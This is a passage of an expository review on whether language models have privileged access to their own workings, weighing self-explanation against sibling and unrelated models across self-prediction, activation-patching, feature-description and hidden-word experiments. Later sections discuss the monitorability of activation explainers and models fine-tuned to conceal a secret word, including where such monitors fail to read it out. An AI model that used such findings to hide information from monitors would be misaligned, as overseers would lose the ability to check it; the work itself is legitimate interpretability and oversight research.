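Arithmetic on the weights gives better evidence. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) took the change that turned the Llama 3 base model into its Instruct version and added it to the Llama 3.1 base model:

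*W*(new) = *W*(3.1 base) + *W*(3 Instruct) − *W*(3 base)

The new model performed about as well as Llama 3 Instruct at both 8B and 70B, without any further training. The 70B version reached about 95 per cent of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average performance. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) moved such changes between the 8B models in both directions, and each base model then followed instructions well.

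A weight change adjusts particular entries in particular matrices. If the two base models had started from separate random initializations, the same entries would belong to different hidden units and coordinates, and a change learned in one would act as noise in the other. The two 8B models are therefore almost certainly siblings. This evidence does not show whether Meta continued from the finished Llama-3-8B or branched both models from an earlier checkpoint, but they would be siblings either way.

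### Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B

Meta reports that it trained the smaller Llama 3 models, 8B and 70B, with the same procedure as its largest, and for much longer than is compute-optimal for their size. The 8B and 70B models have activation vectors of different widths, so they cannot simply be continuations of one checkpoint.

A developer can prune a large model into a smaller one, so models of different widths can still be related. Meta said it did this for the small Llama 3.2 models, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the smaller 3.1 models as trained in their own right. The 8B and 70B models were therefore probably initialised separately, which Zhu and colleagues' second test could check directly. If so, an activation-reading test should treat them as unrelated, although their common training data could still help the 70B model predict the 8B model in a text-only test.

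### The OLMo 2 "seed variants"

Song, Mahowald and Hu needed very similar models, so they used variants of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the main text, they describe these variants as different random initialisations of the same model. But for each of the 7B and 13B sizes, their appendix instead lists three variants trained on the same data in different orders, and a final model with averaged weights.

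The appendix matches the procedure Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) describe for making OLMo 2 in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. They pretrained the 7B model on 3.9 trillion tokens, then ran a shorter second stage, called mid-training, three separate times. Each run used 50 billion tokens in a different random order, and they averaged the three results. For the 13B model they ran mid-training three times on 100 billion tokens and once on 300 billion, then averaged all four.

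The settings for the smaller OLMo 2 1B support the same conclusion. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that the published mid-training configuration starts from the final pretraining checkpoint, and that the configurations labelled seed 42 and seed 42069 list the same data files. "Seed" therefore seems to refer to the order of the mid-training data, not the starting weights. The averaging is further evidence that the starting weights were shared, because averaging separately initialised networks would mix unrelated hidden units and normally ruin the result.

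The variants are almost certainly siblings, branched from one pretraining run. Two 7B variants share all their training except the last 50 billion tokens, about 1.3 per cent of the total. Two of the 13B variants trained on 100 billion tokens differ in about 2 per cent of their training. The models compared in Song, Mahowald and Hu's paper are therefore more closely related than the phrase "different random initializations" implies. This makes the comparison a stricter control for similarity, but it does not show what would happen with models that started from different random weights. Zhu and colleagues did train two such models, but on 18 billion tokens, less than half of 1 per cent of OLMo 2 7B's training.

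### Models with private weights

Outsiders can compare closed models only by their outputs. *PhyloLM* (2024) builds family trees by comparing how models continue a fixed set of prompts. It traced several of OpenAI's early instruction-following models to the GPT-3 models they were fine-tuned from. But it also found that Mistral's small and large models of February 2024 were strongly similar, and attributed this to a probable common training set. Newer versions of GPT-4 resembled each other and differed sharply from older versions, which could reflect a new base model or only different fine-tuning.

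Comparing outputs therefore cannot establish shared weights, especially since Llama-2-7B's predictions can be closer to an unrelated model's than to those of its own fine-tunes. The developer could run a weight test privately and publish only the *p*-value. Otherwise, researchers have to rely on the developer's account, as readers of Lindsey's work on Claude do, or make the siblings themselves. If a company offers fine-tuning as a service, researchers can fine-tune one fixed version of a model twice on different data. The two resulting models are siblings, provided the company starts both from the same weights.

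## What does a self-advantage over an unrelated model show?

A self-advantage over an unrelated model shows that the target has something the other model lacks that helps it predict itself. This may be privileged access, but there are three other possible explanations. The target may be a more capable explainer in general. In an activation-reading test, it may do better because the vectors are already in its own coordinate system. Or it may do better because the answer it would give to the same prompt is a good predictor of the answer it gave as the target.

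Experimenters can rule out greater capability as the explanation by running the comparison in both directions, and avoid the coordinate problem by using only text. Similar behaviour is harder to rule out, because a model always behaves most like itself.

### Models predicting their own answers

The best-known result comes from Binder and colleagues, who recorded a model's answer to a prompt with randomness switched off. In a separate conversation, they asked the model about some property of the answer it would give. For example, they gave it the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of its continuation. Other questions asked whether the model would reply with an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

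Before fine-tuning, the models were poor at this. GPT-4o got 32.6 per cent right on average, about the same as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, taken from six datasets, and tested it on six other datasets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4 per cent.

The comparison model was a second model trained on the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama with only 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama's predictions of it. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models did. GPT-3.5's advantage was statistically significant but very small, at 0.8 points. Such a small lead is hard to interpret, because a much stronger model's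 general ability can compensate for its lack of knowledge about the target.

Binder and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- The outsider might have needed more data. But in a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2 per cent.
- The models might have memorised facts about themselves before the experiment. In that case they should have done well before the fine-tuning, and they did not.
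- Self-prediction training might have made the models' behaviour easier to predict. The researchers resampled the prompts so that the answers were about equally varied before and after training, and the self-advantage remained.

They also tested whether the models could predict how likely their various answers were. They sampled 20 answers to each prompt with randomness switched on, and compared the frequencies with the probabilities the models predicted. For Llama 70B, on a task about continuing lists of animals, the average error was 23.0 points before training, 21.3 after cross-prediction training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. The training examples had contained only the most likely answer, so Llama's predictions of the other probabilities must have come from somewhere else. Llama improved less on other properties.

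The ability was narrow. Models did badly at predicting some simple properties of their output, such as its third word, and anything that depended on a long answer, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They could not predict whether their answers would be biased towards a user's opinion. Training on self-prediction also did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, or on tasks in which copies of a model had to coordinate.

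### Ruling out general capability

Li and colleagues ran two experiments in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are unrelated and of similar size. The first experiment used *activation patching*, a way of finding out which internal activations affect a model's answer. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the target on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", together with a list of possible answers.
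2. They run it again on a matching sentence, "Rome is the capital of", and save the activations at one token position. They average these over a block of eight layers in Llama or nine in Qwen.
3. They return to the Paris sentence and insert the saved vector at the same position, throughout the same block of layers.
4. They record whether the target's answer changes, and to what. It might change from France to Italy, for example.

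The explainer gets the Paris sentence, the position, the layers and the inserted vector. It has to predict whether the answer would change and what the answer would be. An exact match requires both predictions to be right.

The second experiment was the text-only task, which used multiple-choice questions with a planted hint. The explainer had to judge whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and name the answer the target would give without it.

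Without training, the models could not do either task. Qwen's exact-match score on itself was 5.0 per cent for patching and 8.9 per cent for hints. The table gives the scores after training, with the results from Binder and colleagues for comparison.

| Test | Target | Target's score on itself | Other model's score | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama) | 9.9 |
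| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen) | 6.9 |
| Planted hints | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama) | 25.3 |
| Planted hints | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen) | 7.1 |
| Properties of answers | Llama 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) | 16.7 |
| Properties of answers | GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama) | 12.8 |

In all three tests, each model explains itself better than the other model explains it. General capability alone cannot produce this pattern, called a crossover, because the more capable model would then score higher on both targets.

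The bookkeeping introduced earlier also gives the size of the effect. For patching,

(64.0 + 48.6) − (54.1 + 41.7) = 16.8

or 8.4 points per model, once differences in the explainers' skill and the targets' ease have cancelled. The standard errors that Li and colleagues report imply an uncertainty of about 1.1 points on the 16.8, if the four errors are independent. That covers the choice of test questions but not how much the scores would vary if somebody trained the explainers again.

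The cancelled terms can be calculated from the same scores. Averaged over both targets, Qwen is only 1.5 points better than Llama at explaining patching. But Qwen is 13.9 points easier to explain than Llama. Comparing Qwen's 64.0 on itself with its 41.7 on Llama would therefore give a gap of 22.3 points, most of which comes from Qwen being easier to explain rather than from self-knowledge.

The same calculation gives 32.4 points for hints, or 16.2 per model, and 29.5 points for the properties of answers, or about 15 per model. The figure for hints is less secure, because the two targets received different hints. Qwen was told that the answer was a certain letter, while Llama was told that this letter was the answer to the previous, unrelated question. Li and colleagues chose the wordings so that each target would change its answer about half the time. But if Qwen is better at judging the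 effect of plain hints than of odd ones, that would contribute to the crossover even if Qwen had no special knowledge of itself.

### Do coordinates explain the patching result?

The match term includes everything that helps a particular explainer with a particular target, so a crossover does not rule out the other two rival explanations. In the patching experiment, it may help Qwen that its own vectors arrive in coordinates it already uses, while Llama has to learn to read them.

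One of Li and colleagues' checks limits how much this can explain. They trained further explainers without giving them the inserted vector at all.

| Target | Explains itself, with the vector | Explains itself, without the vector | Other model, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |

Qwen without the vector scores 59.9, which is 5.8 points higher than Llama with it. If coordinates were the only difference between the two models, Llama should score about 59.9 even if it could not read Qwen's vectors at all. It scores 54.1, so something other than coordinates must be helping Qwen. On the other target, Llama without the vector beats Qwen with it by 3.5 points.

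This argument could fail if a vector in unfamiliar coordinates distracts the explainer, which might make it worse than no vector. Training should teach an explainer to ignore useless input, but perhaps not completely. Training Llama to explain Qwen without the vector would test this directly. Li and colleagues do not report a score for that setup, or for Qwen explaining Llama without the vector. Without these scores, we can't tell how much of the full 9.9-point gap comes from reading the vector.

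The check also shows that the vector contributes little. An explainer that never receives it has no information about whether the second sentence was about Rome or Cairo, yet it scores only about 4 points lower. Most of the score must come from predicting the target's normal answer and which positions and layers affect it. Much of what this activation-reading test measures could therefore be measured with text.

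The hint experiment supports the same conclusion. It uses only text, yet its crossover is about twice as large as the one for patching.

### Similar behaviour remains

In the hint experiment, a fully correct explanation must include the answer the target model gives without the hint. When Qwen explains itself, it can find that answer by answering the question. Llama can answer the question too, but using its own answer will make the explanation wrong whenever Qwen's answer is different. Qwen therefore has a large advantage even if it has no information about how hints affect it.

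Some of the advantage seems to concern the hints themselves. On the simpler question of whether a hint would change Qwen's answer, Qwen scored 87.0 and Llama scored 70.5 in macro F1, which gives equal weight to cases where the answer changes and cases where it doesn't. But behaving like Qwen would also help a model predict this, since a hint can only change Qwen's answer if Qwen would have answered differently without it.

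The problem is at least as serious for Binder and colleagues. They deliberately chose pairs of models that behave differently, and prompts that different models answer in varied ways. They did this because, if all models answered alike, an outsider could predict the target just by answering the prompt, and the test would reveal nothing. But the same choice puts any outsider that predicts this way at a disadvantage.

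In the sentence about the summits of Mount something, a target that would write "Fuji" can find the second character by starting to complete the sentence. An outsider that would have written "Everest" has to predict which mountain the target would name, and 30,000 examples about other prompts are unlikely to reveal that. More data can teach an outsider the target's general tendencies but not its answer to every prompt, which may be why GPT-4o stopped improving after 10,000 examples.

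A third model that would also write "Fuji" could answer correctly without any access to the target. Neither experiment included such a model among its outsiders, and the additional checks by Binder and colleagues do not make up for this. For example, a model that behaves almost like Llama should also be well calibrated about Llama, because its own probabilities would be nearly the same.

### Comparing explanations without special training

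Two studies found self-advantages in models that had no training in explaining themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps somebody else predict its next decision. A model might decide, for instance, that a patient has heart disease, and explain why. A separate predictor model sees the decision and has to say what the first model would decide about a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It makes this prediction once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

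score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the score is 10/30, or about 33 per cent.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had made the same decision. They used the three best models from each of five families. The predictors also came from other families, so they could not benefit from resembling the model they were predicting.

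| Family | With own explanations | With another family's explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

The advantage is consistent but small. Explanations from unrelated models provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit. For a predictor that is right 70 per cent of the time without help, a 3-point difference in the score is less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

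Part of the advantage may also come from text that was available only to the original model. Most of these models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a model can draw on that text when it explains itself. The Gemma models do not reason in this way, so Mayne and colleagues take the Gemma advantage, which is the smallest of the five, as evidence of introspection.

The Gemma result is still open to the objection from similar behaviour, because the replacement explanation came from a model explaining its own decision, not the target's. Two models might both diagnose a patient with heart disease, one because of his age and the other because of his chest pain. Even if both described their reasons accurately, the second model's explanation would be a poor guide to what the first would do with a younger patient. Requiring the same decision ensures that the models agree on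 one case, but the predictor has to judge neighbouring cases, where they may differ. A model from the same family might have shared more of the target's reasons, but the comparison excluded all such models.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, compared models on a set of four tasks called Introspect-Bench, again without fine-tuning:

- predicting a given word, from the first to the tenth, of the model's own response
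- predicting which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length
- working out which of five versions of a question had produced a response
- writing indirect clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model then has to guess

On average, models did better on themselves than other models did on them (*p* = 0.021). The score for the other models was an average over only the best-scoring ones, which should make a self-advantage harder to obtain than an average over all of them would.

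The word-guessing task is an especially clear example of how resemblance could produce this result. A copy of a model guesses well from the model's clues if both have the same associations, and this requires no self-knowledge from either. The task also separates the models poorly, since nearly all of them scored above 90 per cent.

The choice of comparison models makes the average harder to interpret. The ten models that Naphade and colleagues list include three from OpenAI and three from Google's Gemini series, so a model's comparison group could include others from the same company. A single average does not show whether those models predicted the target more accurately than the rest. Their results table also gives an average of 64.2 per cent for self-prediction, below the overall averages of five individual models. If those averages measure how well each model predicts the whole group,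 a capable model can predict other models about as well as a typical model predicts itself.

### When an unrelated model does just as well

A model that explains itself has every possible source of help: its capability, its coordinates, its similarity to the target and any privileged access. If it cannot beat an equally capable unrelated model, none of these gives it a measurable advantage on that task. Finding no self-advantage in a well-run test is therefore easier to interpret than finding one, as long as both explainers have learned the task and neither has reached the maximum score.

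The clearest such result is in *Would this change your answer?*, where Karvonen and colleagues used real conversations instead of planted hints. An AI investigator, typically Claude Opus 4.6, looked for surprising behaviour in a target model's responses and edited the prompt to find its cause. Each test question described one edit and asked whether it would change how often the behaviour occurred. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if by 15 or less. The edits in the "no" questions were not obviously irrelevant, because the investigator had thought them worth trying.

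The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 examples about themselves and, separately, on the same number about each other. They then tested the trained models on 1,497 new questions about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. For both Qwen and Llama, the model trained to explain itself did no better than the other model trained to explain it.

Li and colleagues found a large self-advantage for this same pair of models in the hint experiment. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, and offer two possibilities. One is that privileged access is fragile. In support, they cite Binder and colleagues, who found no self-advantage on planted hints when they compared GPT-4o with Llama 70B.

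The other possibility is that varied questions require more training data. Both explainers would first have to learn how the target generally behaves, and only then could the self-trained model learn to use any other information it has about itself. The existing evidence does not settle this. In Li and colleagues' experiments on describing features, the self-explainer's lead was greatest when training data were scarce, the opposite of what we would expect if varied questions required more data. But shared coordinates could explain that lead, and they would not directly affect a text-only test.

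Karvonen and colleagues also showed every explainer the target's actual response, while Li and colleagues showed only the question and the hint, and this difference may matter more. An outsider that can read the target's response doesn't have to guess it, so it is at less of a disadvantage if it behaves differently from the target. Karvonen and colleagues asked only for a yes or no, so no explainer had to name what the target would say instead. If much of the self-advantage on hints came from the explainer behaving like the target, these changes should shrink it. Nobody has yet tested this by running the hint experiment on the same models both with and without the target's response.

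The null result may mean only that the test left little room for a self-advantage. All four explainers matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts but had no training on the target. Perhaps the transcripts contain nearly all the information useful for predicting the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the highest achievable score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edited prompt.

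Changes in the self-trained model's behaviour during training are a less likely explanation. In a preliminary check, the researchers trained another version of Qwen with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and its predictions were no better.

The null result in the temperature experiment by Song and colleagues is much weaker evidence, because the models performed no better than chance. In one condition, a model judged its own temperature just after writing a sentence. In the other two, it judged the temperature from a finished sentence that either it or a different model had written.

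Temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect. It changes the scores for the next token after the last layer has produced them, so the network never receives it as an input. A model's only evidence is the text it has written, which an outsider can read too. The model could still have an advantage in principle, because it could detect words in the text to which it would normally give low probability. But an outsider that gives words very similar probabilities would detect the same ones.

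## When the explainer reads activations, does a model still beat its relatives?

When researchers feed a model's activations to several explainers, the model's closest relatives can describe them about as well as the model itself. The main evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained five models to describe the inner workings of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3-8B, the target's closest relative among the five, matched the target on all three kinds of vector they tried. Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of the same size, scored less than half as high as the target on two of them.

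### The feature-description task

The task is to say what kind of text activates a given direction in the target's residual stream. Li and colleagues set it up as follows:

1. They took directions from sparse autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 131,000 directions for each layer. A public website, Neuronpedia, supplied short machine-written descriptions of them.
2. They asked the explainer what a direction means at a certain layer, and inserted the direction itself at the point in the question where a word's embedding would normally go.
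3. They trained the explainer to reply with the published description.
4. They tested it on 1,550 directions left out of the training, on full activations from ordinary web text, and on differences between two activations, such as those for matching sentences about Paris and Rome.

To score a description, they gave it and some text to another model, the simulator, which predicted how strongly the direction would respond at each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the target's real responses, multiplied by 100.

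An explainer can raise this score by improving on the published descriptions, which are often poor. For example, one direction responds to phrases such as "rather than", but its published description mentions technical and computational terms. The trained explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts. On the held-out directions, the target's descriptions of itself scored 45.1, and the published ones scored 43.3.

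| Explainer | Held-out directions | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest training direction | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
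| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 36.4 | 43.5 | 20.1 |

On full activations, the target's self-advantage over Qwen is 28.6 points. The share of this gap that each sibling closes is

Llama-3-8B: (49.3 − 21.1) / (49.7 − 21.1) = 28.2 / 28.6 ≈ 99%

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: (46.9 − 21.1) / (49.7 − 21.1) = 25.8 / 28.6 ≈ 90%

The remaining 0.4-point gap between the target and Llama-3-8B is smaller than the standard error of either score, about 0.6 points. It is also smaller than the 0.9 points the target gained when Li and colleagues trained it with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. On activation differences, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher than the target. In these results, the target has no measurable self-advantage over its nearest sibling.

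The Instruct model's deficit of 2.8 points is too large to dismiss as sampling error. It may reflect how instruction tuning changed the activations, but it may also reflect the prompt format, because Li and colleagues questioned only this model in a chat format. Before any training, the Instruct model described the target's activations about as well as the target did (43.5 against 43.3).

### Why the gap is smaller on held-out directions

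The target beats Qwen by only 4.5 points on the held-out directions. These come from the same autoencoders as the training examples, so Qwen could learn to interpret directions like them during training. Full activations are a different kind of vector, usually a mixture of many such directions, and no explainer saw any in training. Qwen had much more to learn about the target's coordinates than the target and its siblings did, and it apparently could not apply what it learned to full activations.

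A simple lookup method that uses no language model at test time scored 40.7 on full activations, nearly twice Qwen's score. For each test vector, it finds the most similar direction among the training examples from the same layer and copies that direction's description. The target beat this method by 9.0 points, about a third of its 28.6-point lead over Qwen. Most of the lead over Qwen therefore reflects Qwen's difficulty with the input, not a limit on what an outsider can find out.

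Another experiment shows how little a model has to learn to read vectors in its own lineage's coordinates. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, kept Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct frozen and trained only a small adapter, which changes each vector *h* before the model receives it:

*f*(*h*) = *αh* + *b*

Here *α* is a single number and *b* is a vector of 4,096 numbers that is the same for every input. The adapter can rescale and shift vectors but cannot rotate them. It reduced the prediction error on descriptions of unseen directions from 4.83 to 1.79. The directions came from autoencoders trained on the base model, so a frozen sibling was interpreting the base model's features with only this simple adjustment. The offset *b* alone provided about 85 per cent of the best adapter's improvement. It contains no information about any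 particular direction, so it presumably helps the model treat the inserted vector as something to describe.

Pepper and colleagues also tried an adapter with an unrestricted 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Its error fell to 0.64 on the training directions but only to 1.74 on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised many of the examples. An unrestricted adapter trained on vectors for Wikipedia topics also did worse on autoencoder directions than the simple one. An unrelated model needs a flexible adapter because its coordinates differ from the target's, and this flexibility makes overfitting more likely. That would explain why Qwen did adequately on the held-out directions but failed on full activations.

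### Learning from fewer examples

The self-advantage is largest when training data are scarce. For this comparison, Li and colleagues used a different score, in which GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each description of a held-out direction matched the published one. With 1,024 training directions per layer, 0.8 per cent of the full set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 per cent of its final score and Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own.

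The ratios Li and colleagues report imply scores of about 54 for Llama and 25 for Qwen at that stage, and about 77 and 70 after full training. The gap shrank from nearly 30 points to about 6 or 7 as Qwen received more examples. Qwen needed between 1,000 and 10,000 directions per layer to exceed the score Llama had with no training.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model may need little training because it can reuse circuits it already has for turning activation patterns into words, though a sibling would have nearly the same circuits and activation coordinates. A learning curve for Llama-3-8B could show whether related models share the target's head start, but Li and colleagues didn't publish one. Given the two models' final scores, Llama-3-8B would probably learn about as quickly as the target.

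### Privileged access or compatible coordinates?

Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of privileged access. They propose measuring this access by the similarity between an explainer's activations and the target's, which makes access a matter of degree. On this view, Llama-3-8B has almost as much access to Llama-3.1-8B as Llama-3.1-8B has to itself.

The same results could also arise because the explainer's coordinates are compatible with the target's, without the target having any special access to itself. Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access is not enough for introspection. A model also relies on its hidden states when it judges whether a review is positive, and nobody thinks that is introspection. They would want evidence of a *second-order* representation, meaning an internal state that represents something about another internal state. Accurate descriptions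 alone cannot provide this evidence.

The experiment with Llama-3.1-70B helps test these interpretations. Li and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the description task. The projection that converts the target's vectors started from random numbers in one version and from the map they had fitted on web text in the other. The explainer's size and general ability were the same in both, so the difference in scores comes from the starting projection.

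The fitted projection raised the 70B model's score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, closing 57 per cent of its gap to the target. On the held-out directions it scored 45.2, level with the target's 45.1. Alignment should help under either interpretation, but if a model had access to its features that no other model could share, the 70B model should still have scored below the target on the held-out directions.

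This makes "privileged" an awkward word, because anyone who can run both models can fit the projection without relying on the target's ability to describe itself. Similarity of activations may well explain why some models make better explainers, but an outsider can acquire at least part of that similarity.

The target still leads the aligned 70B model by 15.9 points on full activations. This lead cannot come from something unique to the target, because Llama-3-8B scores almost as high. An imperfect projection may account for some of it. Li and colleagues fitted each projection between layers with the same number, although the 8B model has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80. This matched the end of the 8B model to a point less than halfway through the 70B model, where the representations may be quite different.

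It is less clear how Qwen received the target's vectors. Li and colleagues say in their main text that Qwen3-8B needed a randomly initialised projection because its hidden size differed from the target's, but their appendix lists a hidden size of 4,096 for both models. They may have used a projection that the sizes did not require, or inserted the vectors unchanged. Either way, they report no version of Qwen with a fitted projection, so we don't know how much of its 28.6-point deficit would remain with one.

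*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compares self-explanation with explanation by an unrelated model more fairly, because every explainer gets a trained adapter. The adapter first learns to convert an activation into inputs from which a frozen explainer can reconstruct the original text. The adapter and explainer then train together on about 950,000 questions about the text, such as a person's profession or the general topic.

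In explaining activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Llama explainer scored 0.286 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.274 on word overlap with the correct answers. Qwen was slightly better at classification and summaries, and worse at recovering facts. Across the models tested, the paper reports largely comparable results when models explained their own activations and when they explained another model's. The questions were about the text the model had read, so they don't test whether a model knows more about its own features. But the results show that ample training can remove most of the disadvantage of unfamiliar coordinates, even for a model with half as many parameters.

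### Similarity is not the only thing that matters

Li and colleagues also compared each explainer's scores with the figures given earlier for how similar its activations are to the target's. Models with more similar activations generally wrote better descriptions, but the figures covered only four explainers besides the target: the two 8B siblings, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-8B. Siblings also resemble the target in many other ways, such as what they know and which words they associate with a concept. The projection experiment is better evidence that coordinates matter, because it changes them while keeping the explainer the same.

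A smaller replication with Gemma-2-9B was an exception. Here, GPT-4.1-mini scored descriptions of held-out directions from 0 to 100. The target scored 43.5 on itself, but its instruction-tuned sibling scored 57.1. Llama-3.1-8B, an unrelated explainer, scored 34.5, only slightly above the 33.1 from copying the description of the nearest training direction in the same layer.

Li and colleagues suggest that the abilities the sibling gained from instruction tuning outweighed any loss of alignment. In the terms used earlier, the 13.6-point difference is the sibling's advantage in skill minus whatever it loses in match. If the target matches itself better than the sibling matches it, the skill advantage must exceed 13.6 points. The target's 9.0-point lead over Llama is therefore also hard to interpret on its own, because Li and colleagues did not run the reverse comparison, with Gemma explaining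 Llama's features.

Instruction tuning had the opposite effect in the Llama experiment, where the Instruct model scored below the target on all three kinds of vector. It is unclear why the two families differ. A researcher who tested only Gemma might have concluded that a model's sibling has more access to it than the model itself does, and one who compared Llama only with its Instruct version might have reported a small self-advantage. Neither result shows whether the difference comes from access to the activations or from skill at describing them.

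An explainer may also describe an activation correctly without reading much from it. A sibling has learned many of the same facts and associations as the target, so a guess based on them is likely to fit. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiments, where the explainer started from the same base model as the monitored model. The experiments could not show how much of a description came from the activation and how much from what the explainer had already learned.

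*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checked this by keeping the text the same and changing only the model that processed it. The models were fine-tuned variants, each hiding a different word, and the explainer had trained only on activations from the variants' common base model. For the same template and user message, the explainer gave different answers for different variants, and it named another variant's word at no more than 2.8 per cent of positions. Neither the shared text nor the explainer's general knowledge could have revealed which word belonged to which variant.

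### When training on the matching model makes the reader worse

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that explainers trained on a model's own activations were not the best at reading that model. They used activation oracles, which are explainers that answer questions in words about activations inserted into their prompts.

The researchers started with Qwen3-8B and fine-tuned copies of it to use a hidden word without saying it. The words were *leaf*, *moon*, *wave*, *flag* and *book*. "Cooperative" copies gave the user helpful hints, while "strict" copies refused to reveal the word. The researchers trained an oracle on each copy's activations and another on activations from the unmodified parent. They asked the oracles to name the hidden words.

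Every oracle was a LoRA fine-tune of the parent. The oracles had the same architecture, training questions and procedure, and differed only in which model supplied the training activations. The leaf model's oracle is therefore a sibling trained extensively on the leaf model's activations, not the leaf model explaining itself.

These results are for cooperative copies trained only on the hidden-word task, averaged over the words and several kinds of prompt. A close answer is the exact word or something near it, such as "tree" for *leaf*.

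| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Close answer |
|---|---|---|
| The parent | 94% | 99% |
| A sibling with a different word | 71% | 86% |
| The model with the matching word | 35% | 51% |

Training on a different hidden-word model reduced exact recovery by 23 points, and training on the matching model reduced it by another 36 points. The strict copies' words were harder for every oracle to recover. The gaps were smaller for these copies, but matching still gave no reliable advantage.

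Bersia and Gaintseva argue that the oracle receives the information but fails to turn it into the right word, a step they call the readout. When the subject gave hints, a linear classifier could identify the subject's hidden word from the leaf oracle's late-layer states with 93 per cent accuracy, close to the 94 per cent it achieved for the parent-trained oracle. But when they applied the model's final output matrix to the same states, the correct word ranked very low. For the leaf subject, the median rank of *leaf* was 3 in the parent-trained oracle, 15 in the wave oracle and 8,788 in the leaf oracle.

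The classifier result is weaker than it looks because the researchers recorded the states while the oracle was writing its answer, so the classifier could have used the answer's words. If an oracle always wrote "tree" for the leaf subject, the classifier could learn to label "tree" as *leaf*. Bersia and Gaintseva describe adding the subject's activations at layer 18, yet the classifier was already about 98 per cent accurate at layer 4. If that description is right, information about the subject could have reached layer 4 only through the words the oracle had already written.

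Their intervention on the oracle gives better evidence. They removed the LoRA changes from six layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the correct word by a factor of about 1.5 to 3, depending on the oracle. In the wave oracle, it rose from 0.13 to about 0.37. The information must have been available to the oracle, since removing part of its training made the correct word more likely. This test used only 20 samples per word, but the probability rose for all five oracles.

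The researchers also trained one subject to hide both *leaf* and *moon*. When it gave hints, the leaf oracle assigned an average probability of 0.011 to *leaf* and 0.239 to *moon*. The moon oracle assigned 0.069 to *leaf* and 0.143 to *moon*, and the parent-trained oracle assigned 0.060 and 0.320. Each word got its lowest probability from the oracle whose training had involved that word, even though the same subject was hiding both words.

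Bersia and Gaintseva do not identify the exact computation that suppresses the word, but the training itself suggests a reason. Suppose that each activation from the leaf model is roughly

*v* = *t* + *w*

where *t* represents the current text and *w* is a trace of the hidden word that is present all the time. There is some evidence of such a trace, because a classifier could tell which hidden word a subject had learned from its activations on unrelated questions, such as arithmetic, with at least 98 per cent accuracy. It may have been recognising other peculiarities of each fine-tuned copy as well.

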